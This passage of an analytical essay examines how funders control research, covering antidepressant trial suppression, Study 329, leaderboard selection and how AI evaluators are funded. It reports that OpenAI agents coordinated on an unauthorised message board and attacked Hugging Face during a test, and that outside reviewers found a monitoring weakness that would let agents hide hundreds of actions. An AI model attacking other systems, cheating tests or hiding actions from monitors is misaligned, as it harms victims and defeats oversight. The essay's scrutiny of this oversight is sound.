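Even the lowest level of access can be risky for the researcher. A developer's terms of use can forbid some of the tests that outsiders most want to run, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose their account and perhaps be sued.

X, formerly Twitter, told some social media researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Elon Musk, who owns X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after it used data from the site to report that hate speech had risen since he took over. Researchers with official access may hesitate to publish work based on data they collected in other ways, in case the company cuts them off. A single lawsuit could discourage many studies, and it would be hard to count the ones that were never started.

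A *safe harbour* would reduce the risk to people who test AI models. The developer would promise, or be required by law, not to sue or ban testers who act in good faith and follow certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before describing it in public. These testers are hard to tell from criminals, who send many of the same requests. The rules could require testers to register first, but if the developer decides who may register, it can exclude its harshest critics.

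A safe harbour protects people only when they use access they already have. Laws can go further by giving researchers a right to data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say the European Union is leading the way with its Digital Services Act, but they expect the delays and poor data of Social Science One to recur as researchers make more requests under the Act.

### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

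In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over long periods. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then investigated, and the terms of their work show how much of an investigation even a fairly generous developer controls. These details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

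The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, a sensible question about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. But the agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI had investigated. So the report could discuss how an outside test had encouraged the agents to cheat, but not how OpenAI's own training had.

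OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 records of individual agents' actions, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 records. These came from a search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. In their final report, the investigators estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. The first set could not have supported that estimate by itself, because OpenAI had chosen it by looking for attackers. The investigators say the later visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

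They could read the agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI said it had left unredacted, and they spoke at some length with nine of the company's researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or send requests to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. They had to ask for data, so they depended on knowing what to ask for.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, because there was far too much material for three people to read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, therefore did much of the analysis. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but say they might not have noticed if it had.

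They also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from giving outsiders access again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, access worked here much as a grant can, because the company could decide not to renew it and people who hoped for more had a reason to be tactful.

A second review shows what deeper access can uncover. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to study the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses that nobody could have found by talking to ChatGPT, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds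 of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

Both researchers had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. AI companies have an innocent reason for such restrictions, since they worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. But the restrictions also stop evaluators from taking the evidence with them and rechecking it when somebody questions their conclusions.

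### Access to the people who know

Outsiders who don't know what data exist need help from someone inside. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said or done wrong. Mikita Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed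 that access for her work and could not get the company's technical staff to remove it.

OpenAI disputes their account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It also told reporters that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

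The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to act against employees who leak secrets, and OpenAI may be withholding details partly to protect the three people's privacy. But without those details, the remaining staff can't tell exactly what they may disclose. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) he says he believes he was really fired for warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. CNBC (2026) reports that Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from the staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

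The terms that OpenAI announced in November for four outside assessors offer broad access but let the company restrict it for at least one of them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on what each assessment needs, the assessors can get versions of its models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. As described, this covers most of the levels in the table. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information from it for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and will choose which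 employees it may speak to.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if other employees approach Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees are valuable to outside researchers because they "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

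This may work well for an engineer who wants to explain how a monitoring system works. It is less likely to help an employee who thinks a manager has ignored a warning, because the assessors would have to tell OpenAI before they could discuss it properly with that employee. After the dismissals, that employee might not approach the assessors, who would then never learn of the concern.

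## How control of publication changes the record

Researchers who have all the data they need may still have no say in whether their results are published. A company that owns a study can leave it unpublished, delay it, or publish an article that stresses the favorable results. Outsiders usually can't tell how often this happens, because they see only what is published. Antidepressants are an exception, because their manufacturers had to tell the FDA about trials that they never described to doctors.

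### The missing antidepressant trials

A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application and say in advance how it will analyse the data. It must later hand over the data so that the agency's statisticians can check the results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues took the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a published article about each trial.

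| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agrees with the FDA | Article presents the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published articles, 48 (94 per cent) reported a successful trial. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) successful. The trials the FDA judged questionable included some that missed their main outcome but showed a benefit on several secondary ones.

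In each of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the company's planned main outcome was not statistically significant, and the article presented a more favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine of the 11 left out the planned outcome altogether.

The drugs outperformed placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the published articles, about a third more. Leaving out unpublished trials accounts for roughly 0.06 of the difference, because the FDA's figures for the published trials alone give an average of 0.37. The remaining 0.04 comes from how the articles reported the trials that were published. A reader who correctly averaged the results in every published article would therefore have overestimated the benefit of each of the 12 drugs.

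Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also had no comparison group of trials with other funders, and an editor who prefers positive results would presumably prefer them from universities too. Oostrom found that efficacy affected publication mainly for sponsored drugs, which suggests that companies were at least partly responsible. Journals rejecting trials also can't explain why nine published articles omitted the planned result, though their authors may have hoped to please an editor.

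An article can also make a drug look better by leaving out some of the patients. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a review of antidepressant trials in which the published analyses mostly excluded patients who had dropped out, while the analyses that the law required companies to send to regulators included them. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and 42 in each group improve. Thirty patients on the drug and ten on the placebo drop out because of side effects, and none of them improves. The improvement rate is the same in both groups when everyone is counted, but excluding the drop-outs raises it to 60 per cent (42 of 70) for the drug and only 47 per cent (42 of 90) for the placebo.

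Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had published all 15 positive trials. They had also published seven of the other 15 with the unfavourable result clearly reported, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's slightly different count. The articles exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs, and did not exaggerate it when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

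The eight trials that still had no faithful report involved only two of the four drugs. Six had no article, and the other two appeared only in a joint article that used a different method of allowing for drop-outs. Neither trial had succeeded by itself, and combining their results under the planned method would not have produced a success either, but the new method did. New laws, trial registries and lawsuits may have contributed to the general improvement. Misleading reporting may persist in places. Kennedy argues in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that a leading psychiatry journal published a trial of a newer antidepressant as clearly positive after the FDA had judged it negative, though this is one critic's reading of the documents.

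### Study 329

The best-known dispute over a published antidepressant trial concerns Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested paroxetine on depressed teenagers. Doctors at 12 centres gave 275 patients paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. The 2001 article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015). According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft, with limited input from the named authors, who thanked her for "editorial assistance". The company sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to teenagers, a use the FDA had not approved.

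In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the data following the trial's original plan. Scores on a depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Paroxetine's 1.6-point advantage over placebo was well within what chance could produce, and smaller than the 4-point difference that the trial's planners had considered large enough to matter. Neither drug did significantly better than placebo on any planned outcome.

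These figures matched the ones in SmithKline Beecham's internal report, so the company had calculated the drug's effect correctly. But the 2001 article reported only four outcomes as significant, and none of them was in the plan. The internal report had compared the drugs with placebo on 28 outcomes. With that many, even a useless drug might well appear to beat placebo on one by chance, and because measures of depression overlap, it could easily appear to do so on several.

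According to the company's internal report, the four outcomes came from a plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, nobody could have picked them because of their results. Le Noury and colleagues say they repeatedly asked GSK for this plan and never received it. Even if it existed, the article drew a favourable conclusion from a trial that had failed on every outcome in its original plan.

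The two sides also classified harms differently. The company's coding system could record a suicidal event as "emotional lability", which a reader might take to mean moodiness. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' original words without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also read the full files of 93 patients and found side effects missing from the company's list, including 23 among 31 patients on paroxetine and 10 among 22 on placebo. They concluded that paroxetine had increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

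The evidence on harms is less clear than the evidence on effectiveness. Most of the 93 patients had left the trial, so they were not a random sample, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on harms. They also acknowledged that doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of them together, which is one reason they released their data for others to check. GSK denied that the article was misleading and said it reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors.

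In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges including an allegation that it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about paroxetine. The article stayed in the journal without any warning until 2025, when the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that a review is under way. By then other papers had cited the article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), though some of those citations were presumably critical.

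In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force the retraction of Study 329. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) explains that the lawyer who brought it had no standing under consumer law, so the judge did not rule on the science. The same lawyer has since sued again, this time to make the publisher show buyers a corrective notice, according to Demasi's *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*. Publishing the favourable article evidently took far less effort than trying to correct it, even after outsiders had seen the data.

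### Contracts that delay or block a paper

GSK says the researchers who wrote the 2001 article believed what they wrote. When researchers disagree with a sponsor, their contract may determine what they can do. A contract can let the company read and comment on a paper before the researchers submit it, delay submission for a fixed period, or refuse permission to publish. It may also forbid individual hospitals to publish before the combined results are ready.

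Most of these terms have legitimate uses. A company may spot an error or a detail that identifies a patient, and it may need time to apply for a patent before an article makes the invention public. Results from one hospital can mislead because it treats so few patients. A right to refuse permission to publish is much more dangerous than a month's notice, which does little harm. The company may never need to use that right, because researchers who know it exists can soften an unwelcome conclusion before anyone objects.

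Delay can change what readers believe, even if every result eventually comes out. Suppose a company finishes ten trials at the end of each year, and half of them favour its drug. It publishes the favourable ones a year later and the unfavourable ones three years later. At the end of the fifth year, readers will have seen 20 favourable trials and 10 unfavourable ones, so the drug will appear to succeed in two-thirds of trials instead of half. The remaining unfavourable trials will be published later, but doctors will have been prescribing the drug in the meantime, and its patent may be closer to running out.

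### How real results can mislead policymakers

A company can also mislead people about research that it neither paid for nor suppressed. In 1954 a research committee set up by the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favourable to cigarettes and questioned the others. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this *selective sharing* in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, and use a simulation to test how well it could work.

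As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, scientists test whichever of two treatments they currently think is better, and learn from each other's results. This time the new treatment is a little better than the old one. Policymakers run no tests themselves, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist reads all the scientists' results and shows every policymaker only the ones that make the new treatment look worse.

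In many runs the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Nobody had falsified, suppressed or even paid for a study. Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs ended up close to the scientists'.

Some rough arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose everyone knows that a drug helps either 60 or 40 per cent of patients, and the truth is 60. Each success is then 1.5 times as likely if the drug is good as if it is bad, and each failure makes the odds 1.5 times worse. Twenty laboratories each treat ten patients and together report 120 successes and 80 failures. Starting from even odds, a scientist who sees all of this has odds of

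1.5^(120 − 80) = 1.5^40

or about 11 million to one that the drug is good.

A health minister hears from one of these scientists, who had six successes in ten. A rival company then sends her the three least favourable studies, with four, four and three successes. She has now seen 17 successes and 23 failures, so her odds that the drug is good are 1.5^(−6), a probability of about 8 per cent. If she had first heard from ten scientists with typical results, she would still have been more than 99 per cent sure that the drug is good after reading the same three studies. Weatherall and colleagues likewise find that policymakers who listen to more scientists are harder to deceive.

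The minister could also protect herself by finding out how many studies there were. In studies this small, a good drug would help fewer than five patients in ten about 17 per cent of the time, and a bad one about 63 per cent. If she knew that the rival had sent her the only three poor results out of 20, the 20 results together would give odds of about 20,000 to one in the drug's favour. Larger studies would also help. With 100 patients in each, a good drug would help fewer than half of them in under 2 per cent of studies, so the rival would have few poor results to send her.

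The policymakers in the simulation are more gullible than most real ones. They never ask why they are receiving a study, they may count it twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist, and they can't ask the scientists what they have concluded. But Weatherall and colleagues add that people can be misled in the same way without a propagandist. A journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study from each side, when most studies support one of them, also gives readers an unrepresentative sample.

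### One success from an unknown number of attempts

Often readers see a single favourable study and have no idea whether anyone tried before and failed. Suppose a test has 80 per cent *power*, meaning that it detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time, and gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. A company makes k independent attempts and publishes only a favourable one. If the effect is real, all k attempts fail with probability 0.2^k. If it isn't, they all fail with probability 0.95^k. The *likelihood ratio*, which says how many times as likely a published success is if the effect is real, is therefore

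(1 − 0.2^k) / (1 − 0.95^k)

Someone who began by thinking the effect as likely as not should end up with the following beliefs.

| Attempts (k) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 94% |
| 5 | 4.4 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 61% |

After 20 attempts, a published success means very little, because a company with a useless product would get at least one success 64 per cent of the time. The article would look the same in all three cases. Its data and calculations could be correct, and peer reviewers who didn't know about the other attempts would have nothing to object to.

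A full report would often be even more damaging. If exactly one of the company's five attempts succeeded, a reader who saw all five should put the chance of a real effect at only about 3 per cent, because a test with 80 per cent power would rarely miss a real effect four times in five. A reader who saw only the success, and believed it was the only attempt, would put the chance at 94 per cent.

Suppose a reader doesn't know whether the company made one attempt or 20, and thinks each equally likely. She should put the chance that the product works at 72 per cent, which is below the midpoint between 94 per cent for one attempt and 61 per cent for 20. A success makes it more likely that the company made many attempts, because a useless product seldom succeeds on the first try.

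### Private scores on an AI leaderboard

AI developers can easily test several versions of a model before they announce one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice at Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model.

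Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few developers test many versions privately without having to publish every score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good versions each got a score that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above their true score.

If some versions really are better, though, picking the best is ordinary product development, and the company's customers benefit. The score misleads only to the extent that the winner was lucky or had an advantage specific to the test. Singh and colleagues think test-specific advantages are a serious problem. In one of their experiments, training a model largely on data from the site raised its success rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about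 a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 *open-weight* models (those whose developers publish the weights) had received about 30 per cent combined. They also found no guarantee that the version with the public score was the one customers could use.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes with these companies. They say they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show Cohere's model to visitors less often than its rivals' models. They also disclose that Cohere tested private versions of its own as part of the research. Their interest is a reason to check their estimates of how much the site's policies helped each company, but it has little bearing on whether Meta tested 27 versions.

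They also accept that private testing is useful because it lets developers try out unfinished models without revealing them. They would allow it for a few versions at a time if the site published every score. They think some of the unfairness probably developed gradually, as the organisers, who began with an academic project, made one concession after another to large developers.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer rather than how safe a model is, but a developer could select among safety test results in the same way. Suppose 27 versions of a model all give harmful answers to 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and the developer tries 100 such requests on each. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version will give no more than one harmful answer. If one does, the developer could release it and truthfully report a failure rate of 1 per cent or less on the test. Testing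 that version again on new requests would probably show a higher failure rate.

### What AI developers hold back

The leaderboard study could count Meta's private versions because they had appeared on a website that Meta did not run. Research that a developer does entirely in-house leaves no such record, so most evidence about what developers suppress comes from former employees.

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) says the magazine cited four people close to the matter. At least two employees had reportedly quit over it, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he went to work for METR. OpenAI replied that it had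 only widened the scope of its economic research team.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says that some of *WIRED*'s sources thought the company preferred to publicise good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. It adds that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, had also complained on leaving that it had become hard to publish on everything he cared about. Fortune (2024) recalls an earlier dispute, in which Sam Altman rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company.

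Several people have made these complaints over several years, and their accounts fit what an anonymous former employee told Transformer about the vetting of papers. But the complaints all come from one side, and none of these reports presents a finished study that OpenAI suppressed. When a manager turns down a paper, its author may also find it hard to tell whether the paper was weak or unwelcome.

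OpenAI has also published economic findings unfavorable to its business. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee, and that total use by business customers had stopped growing between about October and December 2025. Some of this was easy to miss in the report, but its publication is evidence that OpenAI doesn't withhold everything unflattering. However, the *WIRED* sources were worried about research on harms such as job losses, and a company could disclose disappointing sales while withholding research on those harms.

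### Damaging findings that developers publish

In safety research, developers often publish information that a company interested only in its reputation would withhold. When they release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes how they tested it and may include cases where it deceived a user or cheated. They also report incidents, and OpenAI let outsiders publish their findings about the attack on Hugging Face and the weaknesses in its monitoring system.

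A drug company in the 1990s would have been unlikely to publicize its product's failures in this way, and the developers deserve credit for doing so. Readers can also reasonably trust a developer's good news more if it regularly publishes bad news. How much more depends on what they think it has left out, and they can't count the omissions. A developer that publishes eight damaging findings in a year may have made ten and published most of them, or made a hundred and published the mildest eight, and readers couldn't tell which from the reports.

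When AI agents attack another company, the victim knows, so the developer probably can't keep the attack secret and may prefer to explain it first. A report that a model misbehaved in a private test is better evidence of candour than a report of such an attack, because nobody outside would otherwise have found out. Reporting the test may still serve the developer's interests if the report makes the model sound powerful or describes a fault the developer has already fixed.

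Readers can also learn something from a missing result, but only if they know to expect it. If a developer measured how often its last three models deceived users, and the system card for the fourth leaves out that measurement, readers may suspect that the result was bad. The FDA's files were useful to Turner and colleagues mainly because they showed which trials should have had a published article.

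### Good reasons for secrecy

AI developers sometimes have much better reasons for keeping results secret than drug companies do. An account of how researchers got a model to help design a weapon may teach other people to do it. A newly found way around a model's safeguards will keep working until the developer fixes it, so publishing at once could do more harm than waiting. Developers may also fear that technical details will help rivals catch up, including less careful ones.

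A developer with the best motives would therefore tend to withhold its most alarming findings, and the published record would make its models look safer than they are. Suppose a developer finds 20 ways to misuse a model, five of them catastrophic, and responsibly publishes only the 15 that are safe to describe. Readers would see three-quarters of the findings but none of the catastrophic ones.

Security is usually a reason to withhold a method, but not a result. A developer can report that its model gave useful help towards a weapon in 12 of 100 tests without publishing the requests or the answers. Occasionally even the result would be too dangerous to publish, because criminals who learned that a particular kind of attack works would know where to look. The developer could then wait until it had fixed the problem, or tell a government agency privately, but in either case the public would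 have to trust someone else's account.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding a finding for security or to protect its sales, because the findings most useful to criminals are often also the most embarrassing to the company. The distinction is clearer in some subjects. A study of how many jobs AI will replace does not help anyone build a weapon, so if OpenAI did hold back such research, it would need a reason other than security, such as doubts about the quality of the work or concern for its users' privacy.

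## Which safeguards separate the funder from the finding

The simplest safeguard is to require researchers to disclose who paid them. If disclosure helps at all, it helps by changing how readers treat the result, because it doesn't change how anyone designs, runs or publishes a study.

### Disclosure and the charge of fallacy

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors use information about funding, in an experiment described by Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues (2024) in *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials*. They wrote abstracts of imaginary drug trials and randomly labelled each as having drug company funding, federal funding or no funding. Doctors thought the methods were worse when the label named a drug company, although the rest of the abstract was identical.

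Discounting a trial because a company paid for it could be called a fallacy, since the trial's methods are good or bad whoever funded it. Hughes and colleagues think doctors do this. They compared 697 trials that had industry funding with 835 that didn't, all published in three leading medical journals between 2015 and 2019. The industry trials were more often double-blind and more often compared the drug with a placebo. The researchers conclude that doctors should judge a trial by its rigour, not its funder.

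They are right about the question Kesselheim's doctors answered, which was about methods. But a doctor usually wants to know whether to prescribe the drug, and that depends partly on things an abstract doesn't mention, such as how many times the funder tried before it succeeded. If companies are more likely than universities to publish only their best attempt, the funder's name is useful evidence.

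In symbols, let H be the claim that the drug works, E the published report, and F the funder. Let C stand for everything relevant that the funder knew or chose and that the report leaves out. Paying for a trial doesn't make a drug work, so F matters only as a clue to C. For a reader who knows C,

P(H | E, C, F) = P(H | E, C)

and the funder's name adds nothing. The clue can also count in the company's favour, because companies tend to pay for large trials of drugs that did well in earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the industry trials had a positive main result, compared with 54 per cent of the others. They mention both promising drugs and unpublished failures as possible reasons, but they looked only at published trials, so they can't separate the two.

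Open data can reveal part of C. Once Le Noury and colleagues had the original plan and the patients' results for Study 329, they could judge whether paroxetine had beaten placebo in that trial regardless of GSK's interest. But complete data from one trial can't reveal the results of another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments stockpiled after company trials suggested it prevented serious complications. A Cochrane review later found that 60 per cent of the patient data from the main treatment trials had never been published. It also found that the drug was less effective against complications than the published trials had suggested, so a reader with every record from those published trials would still have been too optimistic.

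Disclosure doesn't help readers when authors leave it out, as in the social media papers that declared no competing interests despite ties to the companies. Even when authors do disclose, readers can't tell from a company's name how much to discount a result. If they discount all company trials equally, a company that publishes everything gets no more credit than one that publishes only the best of five results. Honest companies therefore need a way to prove that they hid nothing.

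### Registering the plan and reporting the result

Preregistration protects the analysis and publication stages, since readers can compare an article with the registered plan and look for registered trials that were never published. If SmithKline Beecham had publicly registered the outcomes of Study 329, readers in 2001 could have seen that the list did not include the four outcomes the article reported as successes.

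Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, tested whether results are reported more honestly when trials are preregistered. They collected 10,120 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest public registry. If researchers report whatever they find, results that just reach the 5 per cent threshold for significance should be about as common as results that just miss it. Among trials registered only after they had started, results that just reached the threshold were 54 per cent more common than those that just missed it. Among preregistered trials, there was no detectable jump at the threshold.

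Such a jump can arise in two ways. Suppose 127 results would naturally fall just to each side of the threshold. If researchers reanalyse 27 of the near misses until they pass, there will be 154 successes and 100 near misses. The counts will be the same if 154 results fall on each side and researchers leave out 54 of the near misses. The test can't show which happened, but either would mislead readers. There was no jump for secondary outcomes, where researchers have less to gain, and the jump for main outcomes came mostly from trials registered especially late.

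Careful researchers may be more likely to register on time. For example, 58 per cent of the preregistered trials had an independent committee to monitor the data, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. Decker and Ottaviani still found the difference after allowing for such features and for which sponsor ran the trial, which makes it more likely that registration itself helps, though nobody assigned it at random. The result also fits Oostrom's finding that sponsorship made almost no difference among preregistered trials.

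Registration does less for the earlier stages. A company can preregister a trial that gives patients too low a dose of its rival's drug and follow the plan exactly. Plans can also be too vague. ClinicalTrials.gov requires the main outcomes but not a complete plan of analysis, and sponsors can revise an entry at any time, although the old versions remain available. A study that Decker and Ottaviani cite found that preregistering an economics experiment made no difference to signs of selective reporting, but publishing a complete analysis plan did.

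A register of trial plans also needs a duty to report results, because otherwise the results of an unfavourable trial can go unreported. United States law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. Yet only 43.5 per cent of the trials that Decker and Ottaviani considered had posted any results. By April 2023 the FDA had issued four notices of non-compliance and no fines.

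Companies follow this rule more often than other funders. Among trials published in the three leading journals, Hughes and colleagues found posted results for 78 per cent of the industry trials they could check, compared with 41 per cent of the others. They suggest this is because companies more often test new drugs, which are subject to stricter reporting rules. A university has less to fear from the FDA if its trial is not part of an application for approval.

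Preregistration depends on nobody having seen the results yet. This is usually true of a drug trial, because the patients haven't taken the drug. It may not be true of a social media company with years of user records, or of an AI developer that has already tested its model privately. A company that checks enough outcomes in its records will probably find one that looks significant by chance. If it then registers a plan to study that outcome in the same records, it is certain to get a significant result, but if it has to use new records, the chance falls to 5 per cent. For AI models, an outside evaluator could get the same protection by writing new test questions after the developer has fixed the model and the plan.

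### Putting someone between the funder and the researcher

An intermediary decides which researchers get the funder's money. This protects the choice of researcher from the funder's influence and, if the intermediary also holds the contract, protects the data and publication. The Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution, is funded jointly by the United States government and vehicle makers. The two have different interests in what it finds, since strict exhaust rules cost vehicle makers money, while a government that has imposed them would like evidence that they were needed.

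An intermediary is not enough if every funder wants the same answer. The tobacco companies also paid researchers through a separate body, the Council for Tobacco Research, which served their interests for decades. An intermediary's value as a safeguard depends on who controls it and whether any contributor would welcome unfavorable findings about the others' products.

The same question arises for a fund that Tech Policy Press proposed in 2025. AI developers would pool money for outside assessments, starting with a contribution from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If five developers paid equal shares, an evaluator who offended one of them would put at most a fifth of the fund at risk, while an evaluator with a single client could lose all their funding. Pooling would give less protection to an evaluator whose findings embarrassed all five, for example by showing that a safeguard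 they all rely on doesn't work. A government contribution would help in that case, provided the government wanted to know about such failures.

In a grant lottery, the funder checks that proposals are sound and then draws the winners at random, so it can't favour researchers whose methods tend to give the answer it likes. In a simulation, a lottery did well against a company with as much money to spend. But the funder still sets the topic and the standard for entry, and only people who apply can win. Winners may also still need a company's data, and a lottery doesn't help with that.

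### Who pays AI evaluators

Third-party evaluators of AI models face all these problems at once, because the developer often supplies the model, the data and the money. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in cash or as free use of its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

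With a fixed fee, an evaluator isn't paid more for a favourable finding, but it may still hope for another contract. If an evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and believes that a harsh report would cut its chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, the report would cost it $300,000 on average, even though this year's fee is guaranteed. An evaluator that refuses payment avoids that loss, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms if it needs the developer to give it access again.

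METR can afford to refuse developers' money because others fund it. CNBC reports that METR announced about $71 million in commitments in August 2026, after receiving $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and pay for their work directly. Anthropic said that the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

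An evaluator funded by donations also has to think about its donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that wealthy donors, their foundations and a shared pool of staff tie many evaluators to the AI industry. His criticism covers the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which includes METR and Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models. For example, the chief executive of one member used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a METR board member once advised Transluce.

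Past employment at a developer is weak evidence of bias. Former employees know where to look for problems, and some left because they disliked what they saw. Shared staff and donors may matter more when several evaluators examine the same developer. Three teams with the same training and donors may all overlook the same fault, and their agreement would be less reassuring than it seems.

### Rules for independence

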